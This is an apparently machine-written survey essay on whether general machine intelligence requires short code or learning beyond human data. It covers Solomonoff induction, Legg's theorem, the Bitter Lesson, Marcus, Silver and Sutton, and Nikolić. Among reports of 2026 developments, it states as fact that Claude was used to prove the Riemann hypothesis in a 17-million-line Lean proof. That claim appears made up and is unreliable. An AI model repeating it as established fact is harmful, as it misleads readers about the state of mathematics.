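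1. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.
2. A program drops out as soon as its output contradicts the sequence.
3. The remaining programs vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights.

After the sequence 01010101, a program that repeats "01" forever still fits the data. So does one that prints the same eight bits and then switches to all 1s, but it needs extra code for the switch. If that code takes 20 more bits, the second program gets about one-millionth of the first's weight in the prediction.

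Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what such a method guarantees. Suppose we count a predictor's error as one bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. With the weights above, the total error of Solomonoff's method is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of any rival whose computer program is 1,000 bits long, however long the sequence is.

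However, some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general procedure can identify them all, so the learner could never be sure that it had counted every program's prediction.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends the idea from predicting to acting. Its agent, AIXI, considers all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards, again favouring short ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is impossible to run.

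Both definitions assume that some program could produce what the learner observes, or at least the right probabilities for it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think this covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, because one can write a program for any task one can describe precisely. That reason is not quite right, because no program can determine in general whether a given program will ever finish, even though this task can be described precisely. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the assumption that nature is computable.

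### What short code costs in time

Leonid Levin found a related method in the 1970s that can actually be run, for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of L bits a 2^−L share of the computing time. If one of them solves the problem, the search takes roughly 2^L times as long as running that program alone. For a 100-bit program that takes a millionth of a second, the search would take about three million times the age of the universe.

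AIXItl, Hutter's runnable version of AIXI, has the same weakness. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Within those limits no other agent is more intelligent in his formal sense, but AIXItl itself takes about t × 2^l steps per decision. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls it completely infeasible in practice and suggests that a practical system would replace the exhaustive search with one that works well in the environments the system will face. Such a search relies on assumptions about those environments, and somebody has to write those assumptions in or the system has to learn them.

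So a short program can be an extremely powerful learner if it has unlimited time. Powerful learning therefore doesn't always take a long program, but this doesn't show that a long program must fail. Solomonoff's guarantee even allows the long program a head start. A rival can gain the 1,000 bits because the short program starts without the information that the rival's program already contains.

Sterkenburg disputes the view, held by some researchers, that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard that machine learning approaches as computers improve. If that view were right, the success of neural networks might seem to confirm that short, general methods are the right approach. Sterkenburg's objection, which is hard to answer, is that for any prediction method that runs on a computer, one can choose a universal machine, in effect a programming language, for which the method counts as an approximation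 of Solomonoff induction.

### Legg's theorem

Short programs also face a limit that extra time does not remove. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) turned this into a result about program length. It defines a predictor as a program that takes the bits of a sequence so far and always outputs a guess at the next one. The predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. There is no limit on the time, memory or data it may use.

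You can build a sequence of bits that a predictor always gets wrong by writing down the opposite of each prediction, then giving it that bit before it makes the next one. For example, if a predictor first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the resulting sequence is 101010..., which a person could easily continue.

The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its guesses. If the shortest version of the predictor has K bits, the sequence therefore has a complexity of at most K + c, where c is a fixed constant. Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n. The sequence that defeats it cannot be one of these, so its complexity is greater than n. It follows that n < K + c, or

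K > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits itself. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't avoid this limit, because one can always build a sequence from the bits that the predictor considers less likely. Legg also shows that predictors only slightly longer than n bits can learn all these sequences. The same limit applies to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards.

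A short predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself, even though it can't learn every such sequence. For example, if a sequence repeats a block of a million random bits forever, the shortest program that generates it must be about a million bits long. But a short predictor that looks for repetition will learn the sequence once the block has repeated.

### Whether the world contains such sequences

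Legg also showed that the hard sequences all take extremely long to compute. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits some program can output in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit from the first program on its list whose output matches. If it cannot learn a sequence, then any program that outputs that sequence must take at least 2^n steps to produce the first n bits, for infinitely many n. For n = 300, that is about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. It seems very unlikely that the weather, a conversation or anything else that produces data at an ordinary pace would generate one.

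But the predictor that learns all the others is far too slow to use. After 100 bits, it would need about 10^61 steps for its next guess. Predictors that have to answer quickly still face the problem. Legg points out that his proof also works if complexity includes computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. For every fast predictor, some sequence can be produced nearly as quickly as the predictor runs, and the predictor always gets it wrong.

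Encryption is a similar everyday example. Given a 256-bit key, a laptop running a modern cipher can almost instantly produce a long stream of bits that nobody knows how to predict without the key. A short program could in principle find the key by trying all 2^256 possibilities, but in practice it would never finish. A program with the key built in can predict the stream immediately, so built-in information can replace learning that would take too long.

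This still doesn't mean that a machine needs long code to surpass people. People cannot predict an encrypted stream either, and if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, Legg's theorem applies to people too. The theorem also concerns the predictor's state when it starts predicting the sequence. A short program that has read a library has stored some of the text, so it may no longer be simple in Legg's sense.

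If anything, Legg's result counts against the claim that minimal code is necessary, because it shows that complete generality up to a high level of complexity rules out minimal code unless the missing information comes from earlier learning.

He adds that beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, mathematicians working in a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. Finding very general learners is therefore at least partly a matter of trial and error, much as Turing expected for his child machine.

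### How short the code of a language model is

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he has worked for a decade on reducing language models to their essentials. In *microgpt*, Karpathy (2026) presents a single 200-line Python file that trains a language model and then generates text with it, using no outside libraries. He describes the file as the full algorithm and everything else that developers add as "just efficiency".

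According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the program trains a tiny model with 4,192 weights. The model learns from a list of 32,000 first names, one letter at a time, in 1,000 steps. Its average error starts at about 3.3, the value for a blind choice among 27 symbols, and falls to about 2.37, equivalent to a blind choice among 11. The program would take far too long to train a large model. Real training code is much longer because it has to keep thousands of chips busy, but the extra code adds speed and hardly any knowledge of the world.

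Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) puts large models at hundreds of billions of weights, and anyone can download several models of this size. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) puts the usual amount of training text at trillions of words. The comparison below uses round numbers for both.

| What one counts | Assumption | Approximate size |
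|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's program | 200 lines of 50 characters | 10 kilobytes |
| Human genome | 2 bits per base pair, as an upper limit | 775 megabytes |
| Weights of a large language model | 500 billion weights of 2 bytes | 1 terabyte |
| Training text of that model | 10 trillion words of 6 bytes | 60 terabytes |

The program is nearly 80,000 times smaller than the genome, while the weights are about 1,300 times larger. The first figure leaves out the Python interpreter that the program needs, which takes up tens of megabytes. Sterkenburg notes more generally that changing the programming language alters the length of the shortest program by a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large for any one object. Even so, the program and interpreter together are smaller than the genome's upper limit.

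If only the program counts, language models easily meet the condition of minimal code. But so does practically every other neural network, which makes the condition useless for telling promising designs from poor ones. If all the information people supply counts, language models fail the condition by a huge margin, because their makers give them 60 terabytes of human writing.

There is a good case for counting at least some of this text. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that developers have moved human knowledge from the program into the data. They now sometimes choose training text for its effect on particular tests. The post compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Karpathy similarly says in TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in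 on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025) that people also shape a model through the examples and rewards they choose for its later training.

But a fair comparison must also count what people tell a child. A generous estimate is that a child hears a hundred million words, or about 600 megabytes of text, which is close to the upper limit for the genome. On these figures, a large language model is trained on 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. It gets none of what a child sees and touches unless its developers add pictures or other data.

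### Learning from a child's quantity of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a language model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Its two main tracks allow up to 10 million and 100 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules let a model go through its text ten times and don't limit computation.

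The results show that a model can learn some things without trillions of words. In the first round, the organizers reported that the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests, which cover grammar and some language understanding. The 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. These improvements all change how a model learns, without requiring its makers to write in facts about the world.

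Models that pass grammar tests can still do far less than large models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development produced a model that communicates well. Despite the challenge's name, only 39% of the words in the first round's training collections were of a kind that children plausibly encounter, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The challenge used only English until *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track that adds Dutch and Chinese.

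BabyLM also shows why little code and little data are hard to combine. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model given only as much input as a child depends mostly on its inductive bias, the assumptions that come from its design, training procedure and starting weights. A model can use more data to correct poor assumptions, so one with less data has to be given better assumptions at the start. People may be able to learn language from so few words partly because evolution has given them good assumptions. If so, a machine that started with less information than a genome contains would need more data than a child to reach the same level.

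### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for building in as little knowledge as possible in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He sees the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their program. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that started with much less of it.

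He gives two reasons for the pattern. First, computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it improves without new ideas, while researchers' knowledge grows more slowly. Second, the world is endlessly complex, so nobody will ever finish writing down how space, objects and other agents work. He concludes that developers should build in only the methods that can discover such things, mainly search and learning.

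Sutton's history is open to interpretation. He presents Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as a triumph of massive search over human chess knowledge, while Chollet uses the same machine as his example of built-in knowledge. Both descriptions have some merit, because Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and judged them by criteria that its engineers had largely written. Sutton also notes that learning did not play a big role in Deep Blue.

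His lesson is a version of the cost claim. He says general methods are the most effective in the long run, not that a machine full of hand-written knowledge could never surpass people. The lesson is also more about hand-written knowledge than program length. He could accept a very long program for searching or learning, but would object to even a short list of facts about objects.

### Marcus's case for more innate structure

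The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI researchers have gone too far in this direction. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. Marcus cites two mathematical results against starting with nothing innate. One shows that no learning algorithm is best for all problems, so any choice of *a* favours some problems over others. The other shows that a system always needs some way of representing its data, and that the choice strongly affects how well it learns.

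Few dispute this, since even Karpathy's 200 lines contain a learning algorithm and a way of representing letters. The disagreement is over how much more a system needs. Marcus proposes ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality, the difference between a kind of thing and a particular instance, and a capacity for weighing costs and benefits. In a 2017 debate, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate.

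Marcus's main example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself but had the rules and a method for searching through moves built in. He suspects that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had much less built in, would have failed at Go. He also doubts that building in less is better in itself. A baby ibex on a cliff, for example, is better off with a few good instincts than with a flexible brain that has to learn from falls. He argues that starting every machine from nothing would force each one to repeat a large part of evolution.

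He says that whether general AI needs such machinery is "an open empirical question", and admits that nobody has systematically searched for the built-in knowledge that would help across many kinds of task. His argument weakens the claim that general AI must lack innate structure, but it does not establish that such structure is necessary.

### What systems since then have shown

Language models are the largest test of this disagreement so far, and they support LeCun and Sutton on the main point. Nobody wrote representations of objects or causality into them, yet they reason about both well enough to repair complicated software. Transformer reports little hard evidence that making models larger will stop working soon. The Cyc project has taken the opposite approach, collecting common-sense facts and rules by hand since 1984. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*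 (2025) reports that Cyc now holds more than 25 million of them. Other AI projects have used it, but it has not led to general intelligence.

However, language models learned about objects and causes from people who already understood them, rather than working them out from scratch, and those people's understanding may depend on the innate structure that Marcus describes. ICLR Blogposts quotes Sutton as saying in 2025 that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he is unsure whether they are a case of the bitter lesson.

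Built-in structure can still greatly reduce the data a system needs. Scientific American describes a system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao that answers questions about objects in a scene, such as whether one is behind another. A pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao used a network only to recognize the objects and hand-written logic to reason about them, which cut the number to a tenth. With a hundredth of the examples, the system was still 92% accurate.

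In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a similar result from Tufts University. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a system that combined a neural network with a hand-written planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that neither had seen, they succeeded 78% and 0% of the time. These are strong results, but they are for tasks whose rules somebody can write down, and nobody has managed to do that for most of what people do.

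The coding agents of 2026 are a more important case because they combine a learned model with much ordinary software. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, the program its models use to write and edit software. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) puts its length at more than 500,000 lines, excluding the model. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), points to a single file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and concludes that Claude Code is better because of its hand-written rules, not scale.

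The published code shows that the rules exist, but not how much they contribute. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the rules, and running the same rules with a weaker model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers a partial comparison. Claude Code makes its model work through fixed phases, from research to verification. OpenAI's Codex originally let the model organize the work, though its developers have since added more structure. Both agents do well on realistic tests, which suggests that strict phases are not essential, but the additions to Codex suggest that its developers found some structure useful.

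Sutton told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". His objection may not fully apply to the software around the model in a coding agent, because that software contains very little knowledge of the world. According to a study cited by Infobae, an estimated 98.4% of Claude Code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out. The infrastructure handles permissions, tools and memory, while the knowledge comes from the model.

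Mathematics has a similar division of labour. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the proof is 17 million lines long in a form that Lean can check. Lean is a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. People wrote those rules, but the rules do not specify how to find a proof.

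These systems no longer start from a short program if their initial code includes the hand-written software. Assuming 50 characters a line, Claude Code is about 25 megabytes, or 2,500 times the size of Karpathy's file, not counting the model's weights. Nothing suggests that Claude Code would write better software if its own code were shorter.

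## Learning from experience: the argument that human data sets a ceiling

A machine that starts with little knowledge has to learn the rest. Language models learn most of it from human writing, and some researchers think this keeps them close to what people already know. In their view, a machine can go much further only by learning from its own experience.

The best-known case for this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 paper by Sutton and David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. It defines experience as the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Adapting to feedback within a single task counts as learning from experience, even if the network's weights don't change. The environment can also include people. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, though a lot of that experience involves humans.

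The common ways of training a machine compare like this:

| Method | What the system learns from | Does it count as experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of what people wrote or did | No |
| Human ratings | Its own answers, scored by people who judge them in advance | Only partly |
| Practice in simulation | Its own actions in a game or artificial world | Yes, within a closed world |
| Problems with checkable answers | Its own attempts, tested by a program such as a proof checker | Yes |
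| Action in the real world | Effects of its actions, such as sales or exam results | Yes |

Ratings are the borderline case. The system acts, but the reward depends on what somebody thinks of the action, not on what the action led to. Silver and Sutton call it prejudgement when an expert reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good. A human can also give a "grounded" reward, which measures a consequence, by baking the cake, eating it and reporting that it was good.

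### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out.
2. Imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but probably can't surpass people across many important subjects.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in the existing data, and finding them requires testing ideas against the world.
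4. A system that keeps improving needs data that improves with it. A fixed procedure for making artificial data soon has nothing left to teach, whereas an agent's own experience gets richer as the agent gets better.

It follows that superhuman ability across many subjects requires experience.

Silver and Sutton support the third premise with a thought experiment. A machine trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits living in objects, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and correcting their ideas. A machine that only imitates today's experts would presumably inherit their mistakes.

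Ratings create a similar limit. If a rater doesn't see the merits of a strategy that a system proposes, the rater will give it a low score, and training will make the system less likely to propose it again.

In their opening pages, Silver and Sutton say that imitation "in isolation" likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics. This leaves room for human data as a starting point. Their example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Later they make a stronger claim that is much harder to defend, that agents trained in the human-centred way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge at all.

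### What an experiential agent would look like

Silver and Sutton expect such agents to differ from the chatbots of the time in four ways.

The agents' experience would form a long stream instead of separate conversations. A health assistant could follow somebody's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice to what had worked. The agents would also act and observe through more than text. A scientific agent could read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

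Rewards would come from measurable effects. If a user wants to learn Spanish, the agent's reward could be the user's exam results. If the user wants to get fitter, it could be a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. A second network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and would adjust its choices over time based on how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning that happens without human input.

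Finally, the agents would plan and reason in ways that people did not teach them. They might think in something other than human language. They would also use a world model, which predicts the results of an action. For example, before recommending a gym, the health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate would change over the following weeks, then correct the model if the prediction was wrong.

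These are predictions about successful agents, not further conditions. Game-playing programs surpassed people in closed worlds without long streams of experience or real-world rewards. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that real-world experience takes time to gather, since even a very capable agent that designs a drug must wait for the trial to finish. They think this could slow AI that improves itself.

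### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton's own position is more radical. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that predicting the next word is not a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world, and that a model in use does not learn when something unexpected happens to it.

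Sutton's objection follows from his view of knowledge. His lecture slides describe AI's reluctant move towards experience over seven decades in four steps, the last of which is the idea that "to know is to predict experience". By that standard, a model that can predict a physics textbook knows about textbooks rather than physics. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he now thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

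Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work together. A model that has learned from human text can make sensible first attempts at a hard problem, and rewards can then improve on them. A system that starts from nothing might never succeed, and so never receive a reward to learn from. Karpathy objected to Sutton's comparison with animals. A zebra can run soon after birth, so it can't have learned this from its own rewards. Evolution prepared its brain, and Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. This is close to Zador's view that much of what engineers call learning plays the role that evolution plays in animals.

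The replies to Sutton seem right about goals. When developers reward a model for writing software that passes its tests, the model has the kind of goal Sutton asks for, because it learns from the results of its actions. The replies do less to answer his complaint that models stop learning after release, but that is a separate question from whether human data sets a ceiling.

The dispute is also partly about what "intelligence" means. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls learning and having a goal central to intelligence. If they are part of the definition, a system without them falls short of intelligence however well it performs, much as it would on Chollet's measure. If intelligence means performance, Sutton still has to show that such a system would perform worse than people.

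### Nikolić's ceiling

Silver and Sutton think that learning from people holds machines back. Nikolić thinks that machines cannot do without it, though in 2015 he also claimed that they could approach human intelligence but never exceed it. His writings support only part of this claim.

Nikolić (2015), in *To create a strong AI, we'll have to create a gigantic AI-kindergarten*, proposes AI-Kindergarten, in which human trainers would teach a machine the learning rules that people inherit. He thinks this can work because people's behaviour already reflects what is in their genes. He argues elsewhere that intelligence "cannot bootstrap" because it cannot know what its environment will teach it before the lesson happens, so no clever algorithm can replace the time spent learning. He compares an AI that rapidly makes itself smarter to a perpetual motion machine, and says that his training method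 would bring machines "gradually up to our own level".

This would imply a ceiling if a machine that takes its learning rules from people could never have better ones. But Nikolić doesn't argue for that premise, and it is doubtful. Even a machine with exactly human learning rules could have more memory than a person and practise for a thousand simulated years. The ban on bootstrapping doesn't rule this out, because the machine would be learning from an environment the whole time. At most, the ban implies that surpassing people would be slow.

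Nikolić's other remarks are also hard to reconcile with a ceiling. In a July 2015 essay, he describes how safe "a super-intelligence" from his AI-Kindergarten would be, and on his website he says his approach can create AI "of any adaptive complexity".

He does have a mathematical argument, but its target is different. Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, tries to show that ordinary AI, which has a network and a fixed learning rule, cannot even *reach* the human level with reasonable resources. He relies on the law of requisite variety from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which states that a controller needs at least as many states as the system it controls. The steps are:

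- A brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each can store 4.6 bits, which means about 24 distinguishable settings.
- Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10^15 states for the whole brain.
- A vocabulary of 15,000 words allows about 2 × 10^18 five-word sentences of the form adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun.
- So a brain with a single level of stored knowledge could not tell most of these sentences apart, though people easily can.

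His solution is an extra level that rapidly adjusts the network to the situation. If that level has 10^12 states and the part of the network it adjusts has 10^10, together they have 10^22 states, which is enough.

The second step is a mistake, because the numbers of states multiply when parts vary independently. Two dials with 24 settings each have 24 × 24 = 576 joint settings, not 48. The brain in this example therefore has 24^(10^14) states, a number with more than a hundred trillion digits. Fourteen synapses would be enough to give each five-word sentence its own state. Nikolić multiplies correctly when he combines his two levels, but not within a level, and the whole advantage of the extra level comes from this difference.

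A system doesn't need a separate stored template for every sentence, because it can recognize the words and combine them, just as a spellchecker can handle sentences that nobody has stored in it. His total would make more sense if the brain did need those templates.

Events have also gone against the argument. The paper names Go as a game at which people are much better than machines because they combine what they see with what it means. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Five years later, the talk abstract *Artificial neural networks do not adequately mimic whatever is going on* (Nikolić, 2021) still held that the best AI was no match for the brain, a claim that was reasonable then but has become much harder to defend.

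### Does imitation stop at the human level?

The shortage of human data is the least relevant of Silver and Sutton's premises to the claim of a ceiling. They give no figures for the shortage, and even if it is real, it shows only that progress from more text will slow down, not at what level it will stop. A system could run out of new text when it is well below the best humans or well above them.

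AI systems can also learn from data they generate themselves, without human records or interaction with the world. According to Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, researchers from Tel Aviv and Stanford trained two models together from scratch. One wrote short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the sequences. The first model received feedback on how much its sequences helped the second learn, and it adapted them as the second improved. The second model then got better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA that it had never seen, and it continued to improve with more computing power. The models were small, and the researchers stress that the method cannot teach facts about reality. The result fits the fourth premise fairly well because the sequences had to adapt to the learner, although the system had no environment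 outside itself.

The premise about imitation is more important, and it is true in one sense, because a system that perfectly copies a single chess player plays exactly as well as that player. But a language model learns from millions of people who know different things, and it can combine their knowledge.

Combining published findings can be enough to produce new knowledge. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers go numb and pale in the cold, to thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups hardly cited each other, and apparently nobody had connected their findings. Swanson suggested from reading alone that fish oil might help, and a later clinical trial found that it did for some patients.

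A system that matched the best specialist in every field would know far more than any one person, even if it discovered nothing new. Whether it had exceeded human intelligence would depend on the standard. The broad meaning requires outperforming the best humans in each field, which this system would not do.

Human text also contains more than human opinion. For example, a chemistry report gives a result that the scientists did not know when they planned the experiment. To predict that result from the description of the method, a model has to get something right about chemistry, because the scientists' expectations were sometimes wrong. So training on text rewards a model for predicting results better than the writers did. It is less clear whether models learn to do this in practice, because guessing what writers usually report may work nearly as well.

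This also weakens the thought experiment about ancient physics. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion largely by studying positions recorded by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Somebody had to observe the planets, but it did not have to be Kepler. Swanson's idea likewise needed a trial, which other people ran. New knowledge about the world does need testing against the world at some point, but that doesn't mean the system that has the idea must also run the test or learn from the result.

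Systems first trained on human text have since proved theorems that no human had managed to prove. This refutes the strong claim that a system built on human data cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. It does not refute the weaker claim about imitation "in isolation", because these models also learned by reinforcement.

### Learning cause and effect from records

A more technical objection is that a system that only reads can never learn what causes what. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Someone who only watches sees the needle fall before storms, and usually has to intervene to find out which, if either, causes the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that systems trained on observed data can therefore learn only associations, however good their training objective is.

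In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments, which they compared to learning to be a scientist from a textbook. If the system learns a procedure that always reveals the causes, it can use that procedure in a new situation and act on what it finds. It then gets the missing information from its own interventions after training.

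Their simplest test used five variables, A to E, with random causal links that changed every round. An expert program first set each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others. It then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise the target most. A neural network learned to imitate the expert from records, without acting during training.

The researchers also trained the network only on examples in which D had no influence on E, direct or indirect. They then let it act in rounds where D was the most important influence on E, and it still scored close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the ideal strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The network had therefore found and used a causal link that was absent from its training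 examples. This worked only when the network could intervene in the new situation rather than just observe it.

In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each round, and a cue showed which. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when the combination was new.

A harder test used pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The system had to pick the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which. It first had three trials in which it could change an object and see whether picking it up earned a reward. Training the network to also predict short explanations, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature, helped a lot. In a related experiment, the rewarded object was unique in all three features at once, so the network could not tell from the data which one mattered. Networks that had learned to predict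 explanations about shape or texture later chose objects by the feature that had been explained.

Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, and in each one the relevant feature was one of the same two out of three. Chinchilla could solve cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

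These results are good evidence against the claim that passive training rules out causal understanding. Text from the internet is full of interventions and explanations, from scientific papers to accounts of how somebody fixed a bug, and a reader can learn about causes from an experiment that someone else ran. But the tests were small, using systems with few variables and no feedback loops, and the researchers chose the prompts for Chinchilla by how well they worked on the two familiar features. The expert was also close to perfect, so the network had little room to surpass it. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust results.

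The experiments also show an ambiguity in the claim that experience is necessary. The network was trained only by imitation, but during the test it learned from its own actions, without any change to its weights. Silver and Sutton's broad definition counts this as learning from experience. If learning of this kind is enough to meet the condition, nearly every language model agent meets it whenever it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. If the condition requires experience during training, the network is a small counterexample, but only for causal strategies.

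Experience can still add something that human data left out. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, MIT researchers left 13 Claude-based agents on a simulated island for 30 hours. Six discovered that they could throw a block farther by letting go in mid-jump, which the researchers had not anticipated. The agents also generally did better on later tasks than identical agents that had not spent the 30 hours there, which is evidence that experience is useful to a system that already has human knowledge.

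### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since put the idea to a much more extreme test. He left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence without human data. Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, a press release from June 2026, describes a planned "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent is to learn without pretraining or imitation, from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

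This goes well beyond the 2025 essay, in which a system could start from human data. It also seems to conflict with Sutton's views. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, consider artificial data "a big mistake" and think the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a superlearner might master its artificial world and still be poorly prepared for the real one.

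Huang and Lin point to Go, where DeepMind's program became stronger after Silver's team removed the human games from its training. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. Human data became popular because it gave systems breadth. A superlearner might work out arithmetic or invent its own language, but it could not learn English or the date of a battle without contact with people or their records.

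As of September, Ineffable Intelligence had announced funding, staff and computing resources, but nothing its superlearner had learned. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. The six people it added in September include three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Other researchers doubt that moving away from language models is necessary. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still expect language models to make substantial progress.

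If Ineffable succeeds, it will show that a machine can surpass people without human data. That would refute Nikolić's view that human teachers are indispensable, but it would not show that experience is necessary, because another company might do the same with a different method. A failure would be even less informative, since the method might only have needed more computing power or a better artificial world.

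## Experiments on exceeding the human data a system learned from

If human data sets a ceiling, a system that only imitates people should never outperform them, but one that also learns from its own actions should be able to. Systems that learn from their own actions have outperformed people in several areas where a computer can check the results. But a system that only imitates can also outperform its teachers, at least when the teachers are weak.

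### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games from Lichess, an online chess server. The full dataset had about a billion games from 2023, but each model trained only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training included no board, rules or player ratings, and no reward for winning.

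Each model then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess program Stockfish. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500, well above any player they had learned from. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not exceed it.

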